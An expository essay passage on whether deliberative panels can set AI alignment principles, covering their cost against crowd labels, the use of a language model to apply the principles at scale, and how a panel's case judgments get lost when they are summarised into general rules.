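
Panels look expensive compared with ordinary rating. If 100 people spent 12 hours discussing lies in hospitals at $15 an hour, their pay alone would be $18,000, and they might produce a few hundred considered judgments. At 50 cents a label, the same money would buy 36,000 preference labels.

A panel would cost much less per label if a language model applied its conclusions. For *Apertus 1.5* (2026), an open model, the developers had another language model score more than 6.2 million answers on four aspects of quality. A model with a panel's principles in its instructions could do the same, and at that scale the panel would cost a fraction of a cent per label. People could also inspect the principles. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* argues that the public can understand and debate a written constitution much more easily than the choices of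 crowdworkers.

However, the model that applies the principles may not distinguish between them. In the Apertus project, correlations between the scores for the four aspects ranged from 0.84 to 0.92, so the scores came close to measuring a single quality. Perhaps answers that were good in one way were also good in the others. But if a model's scores for honesty and kindness were that closely correlated, they would hardly reflect the cases where the two conflict, which the panel would have spent most of its time on.

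Much of a panel's judgment can also be lost before any model is involved. A panel might consider 200 cases like the nurse's. It excuses the lie when the patient has shown that he doesn't want bad news, condemns it when he has asked his family never to hide anything, and remains divided when nobody knows what he wants. The organizer then summarizes these judgments as "Be honest, but kind." The summary is accurate, and everyone on the panel would sign it, but it leaves out what the patient wanted, which decided most of the cases.

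The loss depends on how specific the principles are. *C3AI* cites research in which training on a few general principles about the good of humanity made assistants relatively harmless, while specific principles gave better control over the finer details of behaviour. A panel could write specific principles, but a long list of exceptions would be hard for the public to debate and would still miss cases the panel never considered. OpenAI faced the same problem when it turned comments on single conversations into general rules, which it says is "not an exact science".

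An organizer could measure the loss by writing the principles from 150 of the panel's cases and keeping back the other 50. People who had not been on the panel, or a language model, would then apply the principles to those 50. If their verdicts matched the panel's in 95% of the cases on which nearly all its members agreed, but in only 60% of the closer ones, she would know that the principles had preserved the easy judgments and lost much of what the panel had worked out. She could then show the panel the mismatches and ask it to revise the wording, or she could give the model the principles along with the 150 cases, including the reasons and the votes of those who disagreed.
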